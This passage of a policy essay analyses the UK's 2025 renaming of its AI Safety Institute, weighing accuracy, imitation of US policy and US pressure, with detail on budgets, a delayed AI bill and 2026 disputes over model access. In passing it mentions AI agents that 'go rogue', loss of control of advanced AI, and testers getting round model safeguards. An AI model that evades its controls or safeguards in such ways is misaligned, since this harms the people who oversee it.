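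On this record, "safety", as ministers defined it in 2023, was broader than the Institute's work by the end of 2024, because it included harms that staff had stopped measuring. "Security" doesn't cover everything they have done since. In November 2024 Ilott and Leung still had "safety" in the Institute's mission statement, but a later version replaced it with "risks", which covers the whole programme.

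### Money and staff

The government increased the Institute's budget after renaming it. It would probably have cut the budget if it had wanted to use the new name to run down the Institute's work. In 2023 ministers had promised to maintain the taskforce's 2024–25 funding every year until the end of the decade, provided that the need remained. Four months after the renaming, the Spending Review, which sets departmental budgets, gave the Institute £240 million, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*.

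The Institute's budget is about £66 million a year. *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (Associated Press, via WSOC-TV, 2026) puts the budget of its American counterpart at about $10 million, roughly an eighth as much. In October 2026 the chancellor, John Healey, promised a further £120 million. The Institute had two dozen researchers in February 2024 and now has more than 100 technical staff.

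The purpose of the new money is evidence of what the government thinks the Institute is for. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists testing new systems, research on their capabilities and risks, and technical standards, all of which would have suited the founding paper. The same package sent the more operational security work elsewhere, with £100 million for a new AI Biosecurity Lab to detect and track biological threats and £70 million for a centre that will look for weaknesses in critical infrastructure. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) also lists £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate incidents in which AI agents go rogue. If the new name had meant that the Institute would become the government's main agency for defending the country against AI, it would have been the obvious place for some of this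 work.

### The critics and the reply

Some outside researchers thought the change was more than a matter of names, and they fell into two camps.

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute objected to the narrowing, telling The Independent that the government risked leaving unaddressed a range of harms it had promised to tackle through the AI Safety Institute. He pointed to scandals over biased AI in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and warned that the public might turn against the technology if ministers did nothing about such risks. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking organisation Full Fact called the change a "disappointing downgrade" of ethics, and worried that ministers would leave decisions about training data to the largest internet platforms.

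Kyle replied that scientists should not rule on what counts as bias, and that his department was handling the subject through its fairness and assurance programmes. This is weak as a principle, since the teenagers' career advice shows that scientists can measure unequal treatment without settling every argument about fairness, but it is more convincing as a description of the Institute's work. The tests the Institute published in 2024 were on general-purpose language and image models, while the scandals most often cited from Australia and the Netherlands involved older systems that welfare and tax agencies used to pursue people for money. The founding paper allowed the Institute to study narrow AI with a high potential for harm, which could have included such systems, but they were never a prominent part of its programme.

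Birtwistle was still right that something had changed. Before February 2025, staff could have returned to work on bias whenever they thought it worth the effort, and the founding paper said their focuses were likely to expand as the Institute grew. After the announcement, they would have had to defy their minister to do so. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026), which compares six arrangements for governing AI, similarly finds that a political decision, not a technical one, changed the Institute's scope. Rost counts this against the Institute's resilience (its ability to withstand stress), which he rates as "strained", though he did all the ratings himself and accepts that another analyst might reach different conclusions on borderline cases.

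The AI Now Institute saw a turn towards defence. Its chief AI scientist, Khlaaf (2025), welcomed signs that the AI Security Institute might investigate the dangers of using frontier models for national security, including their vulnerability to cyber-attack and the chance that an adversary could extract sensitive training data. She feared that superficial checks would clear such systems before they were ready, and wanted the evaluators to be insulated from industry partnerships.

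Her reading of the defence partnership was plausible, but there is little evidence that the Institute has turned towards defence. Ministers had already said in 2023 that it would draw on the expertise of the defence and national security community. Its published work since 2025 is about what models can do and how they fail, not how the armed forces might use them, though it keeps some results secret, so this can't settle the matter. She also wanted the Institute insulated from industry, but it has moved closer to the companies through a new agreement with Google DeepMind and a partnership with Microsoft. So far, though, it has not declared any company's safeguards sound.

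### Why February 2025?

Later ministers kept the name. Liz Kendall replaced Kyle as technology secretary in 2025, and *Liz Kendall's speech at Bloomberg* counted the Institute's technical expertise among Britain's advantages. Burnham kept the name when he moved the Institute to the Cabinet Office. The Institute's directors, De Zoete and Burnikell (2026), also used it when they signed *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*.

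There has also been little campaigning to bring the old name back. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, want the Institute to do more than test models before release, partly because the White House had just interrupted its access to them for 17 days. They suggest that it help build a British industry of firms that check AI systems, which they say would take it beyond its remit as "a security research body" and need "a conscious political decision". They do not propose a new name. Some journalists still use the old one. In September 2026, LBC's *PM acknowledges AI 'risks'* called it the AI Safety Institute, though the same article included a government spokesperson's claim about the best-funded "security institute" in the world.

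The name's survival is only weak evidence that it was accurate. Changing a name takes money and attention, so ministers would probably have kept this one whatever the reason for choosing it.

Accuracy explains the timing of the change much less well. The Institute had settled on its four areas of testing by February 2024, and the bias work had lapsed by about the same time, so if "safety" was misleading in February 2025, it had been just as misleading a year earlier. Kyle could have changed the name soon after he arrived in July 2024, or that November, when Ilott and Leung were describing the government's plan to put the Institute on a statutory footing. A bill to do that would have needed a name for the body anyway. But Ilott and Leung celebrated "a technical authority on AI safety" and gave no hint that anyone thought the phrase inaccurate.

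Kyle's remarks suggest two reasons for the delay. He may have needed his first six or seven months to learn what the Institute did, and the growth in dangerous capabilities may have persuaded him that the matter was becoming urgent. Both reasons are believable and would explain a renaming at some point in 2025, but not why it came three days after the Paris summit or why he first told a foreign audience. The Munich Security Conference was a natural place to announce a security institute, but he would have had to decide to have one first.

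His department's documents also conflict on whether anything new was happening. On 14 February the UK government announced that protecting national security and protecting citizens from crime "will become founding principles" of Britain's approach to AI "from today". Ten days later, in the written statement, Kyle told Parliament that they would "continue to be a driving principle". If the department had only been correcting a label, it would not have needed to announce new founding principles.

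The sentence about bias is even harder to explain as a correction. The staff had apparently stopped working on bias a year earlier, so they did not need to be told to stop, and few members of the public would have known that they ever did that work. Kyle could have changed the name without mentioning bias, but he repeatedly renounced work on it, which suggests that he had in mind an audience that would care.

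## Imitation: copying the new American posture

Kyle's repeated refusal to work on bias, a subject the Institute had apparently dropped a year earlier, is easier to understand if he was copying someone else's language. In February 2025 the obvious source was the new American administration, and journalists made the connection at once. Meyer (2025) wrote in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* that the change appeared to be part of a British strategy of "falling into lockstep" with Donald Trump's. Quinn wrote in *UK Shifts AI Focus to Prioritise Crime and Defence* that it mirrored a shift already seen in the United States. Axios, whose sources revealed the new name a day before Kyle spoke, mentioned it alongside the Trump administration's retreat from safety as a main goal.

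Copying is one possible cause of the resemblance these reports describe. Mimetic isomorphism, copying an admired model when the right course is uncertain, fits the circumstances well. The United States had the most successful AI industry in the world, and its government had just reversed its AI policy. British ministers had promised an AI bill but not introduced it, and Kyle was calling innovation unpredictable. A minister in that position could easily have adopted the Americans' way of talking.

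The Americans had even invited him to do so. In Paris, three days before Munich, the vice president described his government's light approach to regulation and asked other countries to "follow that model, if it makes sense for your nations" (Vance, 2025, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*).

### Washington changes course

On 20 January 2025, the day he took office, Trump revoked a batch of Joe Biden's executive orders. In the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025), he justified this by attacking "diversity, equity, and inclusion", which he said had corrupted American institutions. The revoked orders included Biden's main order on AI, from October 2023, as Trump later confirmed to the Speaker of the House in the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025). Its title began "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy", so revoking it showed no preference for "secure" over "safe".

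On 23 January, Trump replaced Biden's order with the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025), which called for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas" and made global dominance in AI the aim of American policy. He gave officials 180 days, until 22 July, to write an action plan. They also had to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and suspend, revise or rescind whatever stood in the way of the new policy.

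The replacement order does not mention the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration had set up in November 2023 within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. British ministers would have learned from it what the new administration disliked, but not what it planned for its own institute, because it had not decided.

Kyle renamed the British institute during months of confusion about its American counterpart. According to NBC News' *Trump administration cuts 'Safety' from AI Safety Institute*, none of the American institute's staff went to the Paris summit, and its director, Elizabeth Kelly, announced in February that she was leaving. On 20 February, Fortune (2025) discussed whether job cuts might gut it. Yet three weeks earlier, at his confirmation hearing, the new commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had praised NIST's scientists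 and their AI work.

In March NIST issued a new agreement for the outside researchers who worked with the American institute. According to B&T, an Australian trade magazine summarising a report in Wired, NIST no longer listed "AI safety", "responsible AI" or "AI fairness" among the skills it expected. It had previously encouraged researchers to find and fix biases related to gender, race, age or wealth, but now asked them to reduce "ideological biases". It also removed a reference to tools for tracking misinformation and deepfakes.

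On 3 June Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick on Transforming the U.S* (2025), he said CAISI would make voluntary agreements with companies and focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cyber-attacks and biological and chemical weapons. It would also examine adversary countries' systems for back doors and covert influence, and represent American interests against burdensome foreign regulation.

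In its action plan, published in July, the administration instructed NIST to remove references to misinformation, DEI and climate change from its framework for managing AI risks, according to Brookings. NIST's consortium of outside organisations had "Safety" in its name until 29 May 2026, when NIST announced that it would be called the NIST AI Consortium. FedScoop traced that change to a recommendation in the action plan.

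### Vance in Paris, Kyle in Munich

If Kyle took his lines from the Americans, the most likely source is Vance's speech of 11 February. Vance used the word "safety" five times, nearly always to dismiss it, although he conceded at the end that concerns about safety would not all "go out the window". He offered "opportunity" in place of safety, and said "security" only twice, both times in the phrase "national security". Kyle used "safety" only in the names of his old institute and of an international report, and he said "security" about 15 times. Both men were reluctant to talk about safety, but Kyle didn't get the word "security" from Vance.

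The closest match is on free speech and bias. Vance promised that AI systems developed in America would be free from ideological bias and would never restrict citizens' right to free speech. He also mocked image generators that had depicted George Washington as black. Kyle raised the same two subjects together and said that his scientists were not looking into either.

But Vance and Kyle meant different things by "bias". Vance meant a political slant that companies and officials had put into AI, which he wanted the government to keep out. The Institute's early work on bias had been about stereotypes and unequal treatment, and Kyle wanted government scientists to leave such questions alone. Had Kyle adopted Vance's position in full, he would have told the Institute to test chatbots for political slant. Under the Americans' July plan, federal agencies were to contract only with developers who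 kept their language models free from "top-down ideological bias".

Vance also distinguished between stopping a predator from preying on a child online and stopping an adult from reading an opinion that a government considers misinformation. The Institute's new remit fits that distinction, with a team to work on child sexual abuse images and no mention of disinformation. But the British government had announced its plan to outlaw tools for making such images before Vance spoke, so the match is less striking than it looks.

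Both men warned of hostile states, but they emphasised different dangers. Vance talked about authoritarian governments that steal AI and use it for spying, propaganda and censorship. He promised to protect American chips and models from theft, and advised his audience against buying cheap, subsidised technology from those governments. He did not mention chemical or biological weapons.

Kyle did, and he also told of fraudsters who used a live deepfake on a video call to steal $25 million. The dangers he described could come from an American model as easily as a Chinese one, and he reported that people could get round the safeguards of every model the Institute had tested.

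Both speeches were optimistic about innovation. Vance compared AI to the steam engine and asked Europeans to share his optimism. Kyle rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists" and promised to end a decade of slow growth. They disagreed about how caution affects growth. Vance said restricting AI now would paralyse it. Kyle said Britain could have none of the benefits unless it dealt with the risks, because businesses would use only what they could trust. In a statement to Axios before the speech, Kyle called AI a technology "we need to supercharge, not suppress", which is closer to Vance's position than most of what Kyle said in Munich.

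Vance spent much of his time on regulation. He criticised the European Union's laws on online content and data protection, and suspected that large companies asked for safety rules to keep out smaller rivals. He said that America "cannot and will not accept" foreign governments putting more pressure on its technology companies. Kyle did not use the word "regulation" or mention the promised bill, but he assured his audience that the Institute's testing was neither a barrier to market access nor a blocker to innovation, which sounds like an answer to complaints like Vance's. Later he said that governments were not "passive bystanders" and had a duty to use their influence over how AI shapes society.

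They were furthest apart on loss of human control, which Vance did not mention. He ended with a story about a sabre that had belonged to the Marquis de Lafayette, the French general who fought in the American Revolution. He said weapons like it are dangerous in the wrong hands but tools for liberty and prosperity in the right ones, which implies that the danger of AI depends only on who holds it.

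Kyle began with a similar thought, that powerful tools can be misused. But he then cited the International AI Safety Report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, to warn that risks might come from the models themselves. He said that losing control of advanced AI would be "catastrophic" and that the world must avoid it "at all costs". This passage is evidence against imitation, because a minister trying to sound like Vance would have cut it.

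Before Kyle gave the speech, Meyer wrote in early press coverage that the Institute no longer appeared to be focusing on AI running amok. That was a fair inference from a press release that did not mention the subject, but Kyle contradicted it within a day.

Kyle sounded most like Vance when he listed what the Institute would not do, and least like him when he described its work. An official who wanted to copy American attitudes without changing the tests would have written much the same speech, and so would one who cared about the tests and only wanted to avoid an argument with the Americans.

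Vance's speech is also unlikely to have prompted the whole announcement. Kyle's package included new arrangements with the Home Office, the defence laboratory and Anthropic, and officials could hardly have settled all of them between Tuesday, when Vance spoke, and Thursday, when Axios reported the new name. They could have added a sentence about bias and free speech in that time. They may also have known roughly what Vance would say. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, wrote that several of the speech's main themes were much as people had expected, including the dislike of overregulation and the worry about companies and authoritarian governments imposing their values (Brundage, in *Emergency blog post*).

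### No American name to copy

The biggest problem with the imitation explanation is that the British changed the name first, 109 days before the Americans, whose new name contains neither "safety" nor "security". When Kyle spoke, the American body was still called the AI Safety Institute, so copying its name would have meant keeping the British one.

By then, one American name without "safety" already existed on paper. Axios pointed out that Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, had sponsored a bipartisan bill, which got through committee in 2024, to establish a Center for AI Advancement and Reliability, and that he planned to reintroduce it. If British officials knew of the bill, they could have inferred that "safety" was going out of fashion in both parties. But Kyle's new name for the Institute included nothing like "advancement" or "innovation", the words Obernolte and Lutnick preferred,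 which suggest support for the industry.

The new administration also did not welcome the word "security" from every regulator. When Lutnick announced CAISI, he complained that censorship and regulation had been used "under the guise of national security" for far too long, though he also wanted AI systems to meet American national security standards. Ministers who wanted to please him might well have picked another word.

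The similarities between the two bodies' work came later. The list of risks that Lutnick gave CAISI in June was much like the one Kyle had given in February, with more emphasis on adversaries. Officials in both countries probably kept the tests that were hardest to attack politically, since even a government that finds AI ethics too contentious or too left-wing can agree that a chatbot should not help anyone make nerve gas. The order of events alone would suggest instead that the Americans copied the British.

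*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) offers an alternative to copying. It lists the British and American renamings alongside the changing titles of the international summits, from "Safety" at Bletchley to "Action" in Paris and "Impact" in Delhi, and says that each change had an independent cause but moved in the same direction. It also describes commercial and national competition as separate pressures that happen to point the same way. This alternative is useful because governments in similar circumstances may reach similar answers without watching one another. But the paper does not identify the independent causes, so it gives no evidence for the alternative. The common direction it describes, away from checking for catastrophic risks as the main public theme, also fits Kyle's speech badly, because he spent more time on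 those risks than on any others.

Americans disagreed about their own renaming much as the British had about theirs. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, treated CAISI as continuing the old institute's core mission under a new name. Carvao (2025), writing at Harvard's Kennedy School, thought the change marked a turn from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and competition. If MacKenzie is right, both governments kept most of the testing and changed how they presented it, and the British did so first.

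### Copying a stance

A defender of the imitation account can reply that ministers copied the Americans' stance, cheerful about AI and scornful of worriers, and their list of words to avoid, without needing to copy a name. This avoids the problem with the dates, since Trump and Vance had made the stance clear before 14 February. But "stance" is vague enough to cover almost anything Kyle might have said or done, and the reply is useful only if it rules something out. If he had renamed the institute the AI Opportunity Institute, or closed it, someone would have said he was copying Vance.

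The words to avoid are the easiest part to check.

| Word or subject | What the Americans did | What the British did |
|---|---|---|
| "Safety" | Vance dismissed it, 11 February 2025. NIST dropped it from its agreement in March and Lutnick from the institute's name in June | Kyle dropped it from the Institute's name, 14 February 2025 |
| "Responsible AI" | NIST dropped it, March 2025 | Kyle spoke of "responsible AI development" in the announcement |
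| "Fairness" | NIST dropped it, March 2025 | Kyle took bias away from the Institute but pointed to his department's Fairness Innovation Challenge |
| Misinformation | Vance derided the idea, 11 February. NIST dropped it from its agreement in March | Ministers left it out of the announcement, and the Institute went on studying persuasion |
| Bias | Trump and Vance wanted ideological bias removed | Kyle ruled out the subject |

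Kyle avoided "safety" but kept "responsible" and "fairness". He could not have known in February which words NIST would delete in March, so his choice shows that he had no finished list to copy, not that he refused to follow the Americans. He had two executive orders and a speech to work from, and Brundage expected the details of the American agenda to emerge over the following weeks and months.

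Reporters sometimes attributed more to him than he had said. On 20 February Fortune wrote that Britain had explicitly said the Institute would no longer focus on the spread of disinformation, but the announcement had not mentioned disinformation.

If British ministers habitually copied the Americans, we would expect them to have followed later American changes too. They did not rename the Institute again after CAISI appeared or give it the job of promoting innovation, and Burnham was calling for a compact on "AI safety" in November 2026. The Americans themselves have not been consistent. When NIST reorganised its consortium in 2026, it included a group on "Bias Effects", whose subjects include misinformation, and revived one on chemical and biological security. The British evidence therefore rules out continuing imitation, but not the much smaller claim that Britain borrowed from the Americans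 once, in February 2025.

That smaller claim could still turn out to be false. If the government's files held a draft with the name "AI Security Institute" from the summer of 2024, before Trump won the presidential election, nobody could say that ministers took the idea from his administration. A draft from late January 2025 with a note about the new executive order attached would be strong evidence that they did. Public denials don't settle the question, because officials would make them whether or not they were true. When Britain refused to sign the Paris declaration, for example, a British spokesman insisted, "This is not about the U.S." (Newsday, 2025).

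The best evidence of copying is the disclaimer about freedom of speech, which had never been in the Institute's remit. If ministers were only correcting an inaccurate name, they might still have disclaimed freedom of speech to avoid confusion with the Online Safety Act, but the chance is perhaps 10 per cent. If they were copying the Americans or acting under American pressure, the chance might be 50 per cent in either case. These numbers are only illustrative. If the three accounts start out equally likely, the disclaimer cuts the probability of a simple correction from 33 to 9 per cent and raises copying and pressure to about 45 per cent each. It makes American influence much more likely but does not help to decide between copying and pressure.

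Telling copying from pressure would require knowing whether ministers would have used the same words if nobody in Washington had been listening. A government that copies out of uncertainty believes that the approach works, or that people at home will respect it. It is hard to imagine a Labour government believing either about Trump's remarks on ideological bias. Few Labour supporters would have admired the government for sounding like Vance, and Kyle did not claim in Munich that the Americans had found a better way to test AI. The people most likely to be pleased by a British minister renouncing work on bias and free speech were in Washington, and if Kyle did it to please them, he was responding to pressure.

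## Pressure: dependence on the United States

In February 2025 Britain relied on American goodwill for access to AI models, a working partnership with the American institute, part of its export trade, and investment. The new administration had made clear that it disliked talk of AI safety. On this account, Kyle dropped the word to protect these interests. He could have done so without admiring Trump's policy or believing that it worked, which would explain why a Labour minister sounded like a Republican vice president. DiMaggio and Powell would call this coercive isomorphism.

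Pressure also explains the date of the renaming better than accuracy does. Britain had depended on the United States for the same four things under Biden, when both governments were happy to call their institutes "safety" institutes. The Trump administration wanted something different, and Kyle renamed the Institute 25 days after it took office.

### Four kinds of dependence

The Institute could test a closed model before its release only if its developer agreed. According to *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill* (Jackson, 2025), nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, made such agreements with several governments in November 2023. Nearly all the companies that mattered were American, and Google DeepMind, though based in London, is American-owned. The Institute needed no permission to test open models, but it could download them only once they were available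 to everyone.

In February 2025, however, the companies controlled access to their models, and they had no obvious objection to the word "safety". OpenAI and Anthropic used it about their own work, and both had let the Institute test their models when it had its old name. To think the name would affect access, ministers would have had to expect the White House to put pressure on the companies. It did so in September 2026, but in February 2025 ministers could only have guessed that it would.

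In April 2024, the British and American governments agreed that their institutes would test models together and consider exchanging staff. That autumn the UK government was still calling the agreement a landmark, and in November the two institutes met their counterparts from other countries in San Francisco. The partnership was worth protecting, but renaming the UK institute was an odd way to do it, because the American institute still had "Safety" in its own name and its survival was uncertain. If Kyle wanted to please anyone, it would have been the people deciding the American institute's future.

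Tariffs were the most immediate worry. On 10 February Trump ordered a 25 per cent tariff on steel and aluminium from every country. On 13 February, the day before Kyle spoke in Munich, he told officials to work out "reciprocal" tariffs on America's trading partners. Starmer was to visit him in Washington at the end of the month. British ministers had good reason to avoid a quarrel, though there is no sign that anyone in the trade talks cared about the institute's name.

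The fourth dependence was on investment. Here, too, American companies could hurt Britain without their government's help. Jackson cites a Microsoft report estimating that a five-year delay in rolling out AI could cost Britain more than £150 billion. Kyle raised the same concern at the start of his written statement of 24 February (reproduced on the parliamentary records website Parallel Parliament, 2025). He described the government's plan to build one of the world's biggest clusters of AI companies, and said that none of it was possible unless Britain could mitigate the risks. That might have reassured investors, but it is an argument about trust in AI, and Kyle could have made it just as well under the institute's old name.

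### The AI bill

The government's promised AI bill would have mattered much more to American companies than the institute's name. In its 2024 manifesto, Labour pledged binding rules for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. The King's Speech that July, which set out the government's programme, had one line on the subject, that the government would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" (quoted in Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King's Speech*). The law firm Linklaters noted that the session's list of bills did not include one on AI.

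On 6 November 2024, the day after Trump won the presidential election, Kyle told a Financial Times conference that he would legislate in the next year. Tech Monitor reported him saying that the voluntary testing agreements were working but that the leading developers needed a legally binding version. The bill would also turn the Institute into an arm's-length body. Slashdot's *UK Will Legislate Against AI Risks in Next Year, Pledges Kyle*, which excerpts the Financial Times report, quotes him promising the Institute "the independence to act fully in the interests of British citizens".

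Ministers kept repeating the promise in the weeks after Trump's victory, but in milder terms. On 21 November a minister told the House of Lords that the law would put the Institute on a statutory footing, according to Parallel Parliament's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024). In December Kyle assured MPs that developers would face no stricter conditions on safety testing than they had already accepted voluntarily, according to Hersey's *UK's AI safety code won't be stricter when made law* (2024). The government also told the Commons science and technology committee that it would "shortly" publish a consultation on its proposals, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*.

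By February there was still no consultation. On the 11th, the day Vance spoke in Paris, the science minister, Patrick Vallance, told the same committee that the government was committed to a law limited to frontier AI, which would give the Institute its statutory footing, but he could not say when (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2025).

Jon Pearce, a Labour MP, then asked Vallance whether Trump's repeal of Biden's order had affected the drafting of the bill or the Institute's partnership with its American counterpart. He replied that there was "no Bill at the moment", only discussions about what it might look like, and that the Institute was "going ahead exactly as it always has". He did not say whether the Americans had influenced those discussions. When Onwurah asked about Europe, he said it would be "pretty pointless" for one country to end up with completely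 bespoke rules, and that Britain was working closely with both the EU and the United States. A minister who wanted to avoid bespoke rules could reasonably wait to see what a new American government did, even if he was not afraid of it.

Vallance called the body the AI Safety Institute throughout the hearing, three days before it was renamed. He may have known about the change and kept it private, as ministers often do, so his choice of words is not evidence that the decision was made late.

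Later that month The Guardian reported that ministers had put the bill off until at least the summer. City AM's *UK government aligns with US with AI regulation delays* cites three Labour sources and says that ministers had become hesitant to do anything that might discourage AI investment, particularly by American companies. Computing's *Government delays new AI Bill for six months* goes further and says that fear of a backlash from the new administration had repeatedly delayed the bill. Jackson wrote that the sources described the delay as an attempt to please the Trump administration. These articles all seem to draw on The Guardian's story, so they probably rely on the same anonymous sources.

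Onwurah was worried enough to say publicly that her committee had asked Vallance whether criticism by Vance and Elon Musk was why the bill had not appeared. A DSIT spokesperson told The Guardian that the government was "clear in its ambition" to legislate, was refining proposals that would encourage innovation and investment, and would consult in due course. The spokesperson thus denied that ministers had abandoned the bill, but not that they had delayed it because of Washington.

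The government then changed its plans for the bill several times without introducing it. In April 2025 Vallance told MPs that it would focus on artificial general intelligence, usually taken to mean AI that matches people at most mental tasks, and on superintelligence, which would surpass them (Hersey, 2025, *UK's AI law to focus on levels of intelligence yet to exist*). Such a law might not have applied to any model the Institute was then testing. Kyle later preferred a broader bill that would also settle a dispute with artists over copyright, and did not expect it before about May 2026 (Board Stewardship, *UK Delays AI Rules In Favour Of Comprehensive Legislation*). In July 2025 an MP asked whether Kyle would give the Institute statutory powers. Feryal Clark, a junior minister, replied that expert regulators were best placed to deal with most AI systems where people use them (UK Parliament).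 Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, gave much the same answer in February 2026 (Parallel Parliament, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*).

Burnham has not introduced the bill either. Alex Sobel, a Labour backbencher, introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, but it lacked government support and is unlikely to become law (Mondaq, *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*). In October 2026 Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary", but Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute told IT Pro that his plans contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers" (*UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*). When Burnham set out his policy on advanced AI shortly afterwards, 10 Downing Street named a cyber security bill that he would pass and said he had asked the AI companies to be transparent and responsible.

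Trump can't be the whole reason for the missing bill, because Labour left it out of its first programme while Biden was still president. The copyright dispute gave ministers a separate reason to wait, and they are still waiting even though the White House now restricts what American developers may release. Still, if The Guardian's sources were right, ministers in Kyle's department were weighing the American reaction to their AI policy in the month he renamed the Institute.

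The delay to the bill also made the renaming easier. If the bill had passed, the Institute would have had a statutory name and some independence from ministers, and Kyle could not have changed the name in a speech. In 2026 Burnham instead moved it closer to ministers, into the Cabinet Office, which works directly for the prime minister.

### Giving way before being asked

No public record shows that the United States demanded the Institute's renaming. Vance did not mention the Institute in Paris. Kyle gave only domestic reasons for the change, and the reporters who linked it to Washington relied on its timing and tone.

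A government can also comply before anyone asks it to. In the 1930s the political scientist Carl Friedrich called this the rule of anticipated reactions. A shopkeeper who takes a poster out of his window before his landlord visits has yielded to the landlord's power, even though the landlord has done nothing and might not have minded the poster. Someone who watched only the landlord would see no use of power, so the evidence has to come from the shopkeeper.

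Showing that American pressure led to the Institute's change of name would take evidence from inside the British government, such as briefings, messages to the embassy and the recollections of former officials. It would also help to know who first suggested the change, since a proposal from the people preparing Starmer's visit would be stronger evidence of pressure than one from the Institute's own staff.

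The government's conduct can also be evidence. A government that gives way in advance would probably start with concessions that are easy to make and that the other side is likely to notice. The bill and the name are a useful comparison because the same ministers handled both at the same time.

| What giving way in advance would probably leave behind | The AI bill | The Institute's name |
|---|---|---|
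| A change of course after Trump took office | Yes, though ministers had already been slow | Yes, within 25 days |
| People in the governing party who say Washington was the reason | Yes, anonymous Labour sources | None in public |
| An American interest in the outcome | Strong, since the law would bind American companies | Weak, a matter of tone |
| A cost to ministers | A broken promise to voters | Very little |
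| The government's own reason | It was refining its proposals | The new name was more accurate |

The delayed bill fits the pattern of US pressure better than the new name does, mainly because someone leaked the reason for the delay. The lack of a similar leak about the name is only weak evidence against the pressure account, since few people would have bothered to tell a journalist why a minister preferred the new name, whereas the delay upset people in the governing party who had campaigned for the bill.

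The postponement of the AI bill can be used to argue either for or against the idea that American pressure changed the institute's name. Ministers who postponed a law to avoid offending Trump would presumably have been willing to drop the word "safety" for the same reason. But postponing the law had already removed what American companies had most cause to resent, so ministers had little reason to drop the word as well. The first argument seems better to me only if a single group of officials was reviewing everything on AI that might annoy Washington, and nobody has produced evidence of such a review.

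### The agreements of 2025

In May 2025 Britain signed an economic agreement with the United States, one of the first any country reached after Trump's tariff threats. A technology agreement followed in September, during Trump's state visit. *Washington pozastavil implementáciu technologickej dohody s Britániou*, a report by the Slovak news agency SITA, describes the technology agreement as a non-binding supplement to the May agreement, intended to support partnerships in AI, quantum technology and nuclear energy.

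Under the technology agreement, the two institutes were to cooperate on measuring AI models and on standards, improve their understanding of the most advanced models, and exchange staff. By then the British institute was called the AI Security Institute and the American one CAISI. The governments had promised similar cooperation in 2024, when both institutes had "safety" in their names. The partnership may have survived only because the British institute had changed its name. But the Americans had just decided to keep their own testing body, and they had practical reasons to keep working with the British one, which was better funded and had been testing the same companies' models.

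In December 2025 the White House suspended the technology agreement. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser, said that Britain first had to make significant progress in the trade talks. According to press reports that SITA summarised, American officials had grown frustrated with Britain's reluctance to address non-tariff barriers, including its rules on food and industrial goods.

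In this case the Americans made a public, specific demand and backed it with a penalty. Britain had nevertheless been holding out, so its ministers did not give way to Washington on everything. But accepting American food standards would have meant a fight with British farmers, while renaming the Institute offended far fewer people. If ministers had hoped the new name would earn lasting favour, there was little sign of it ten months later.

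### The dispute over access in 2026

In the spring of 2026 the Institute's voluntary access looked secure. Anthropic judged its new model, Claude Mythos, too dangerous for general release, and the Institute was the only body outside the United States that it allowed to assess the model's safety, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank. UK ministers used the results in their *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats* (2026), which warned that Mythos was substantially more capable at cyber-attack.

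In June the American government intervened. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reproduces a Lords debate in which one peer said Trump had given Anthropic less than 90 minutes to make Mythos and a related model, Fable, unavailable to anyone who was not an American citizen. Another pointed out that by then American companies couldn't use them either. The minister replied that the Institute had tested both models before their launch. A third peer said the Institute's staff had found ways round the models' safeguards and Anthropic had released them anyway. He asked for a statutory power to delay or prevent such launches. In response, the minister talked about existing regulators.

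In September, Anthropic did not give the Institute access to Mythos 5.1. The Institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged this in a letter to a parliamentary committee. He wrote that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had access to the model, and that the Institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. The chair of the Commons business and trade committee had complained to De Zoete on 7 September that the committee had been trying to meet the Institute since July (Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*).

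On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their newest models from the Institute until the American government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. A senior official said the administration wanted to make American systems secure before sharing the models with partners, and that this had been its policy "with every new frontier model". The Institute's early access to Astra appears inconsistent with that policy, unless American agencies had already finished testing the model. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, whose report appears in Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

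Accounts differ on whether the request was why the Institute did not get Mythos 5.1. Mint says Anthropic appears to have followed the request, while Bloomberg had reported that the company gave no explanation. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted two occasions within a month when Anthropic had declined to submit a model. The company may have been following an instruction, or may have decided on its own to limit the model to American organisations.

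The British government played the matter down in public, saying that the Institute was still working closely with both companies and with Washington, but it lobbied in private. According to Rozen's *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says*, The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had reversed its decision. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* credits the reversal to Narayan's efforts. The next day Narayan said that the Institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, after weeks of talks with the American government and the companies "to retain access" (The Tribune, *Build machines that serve us*).

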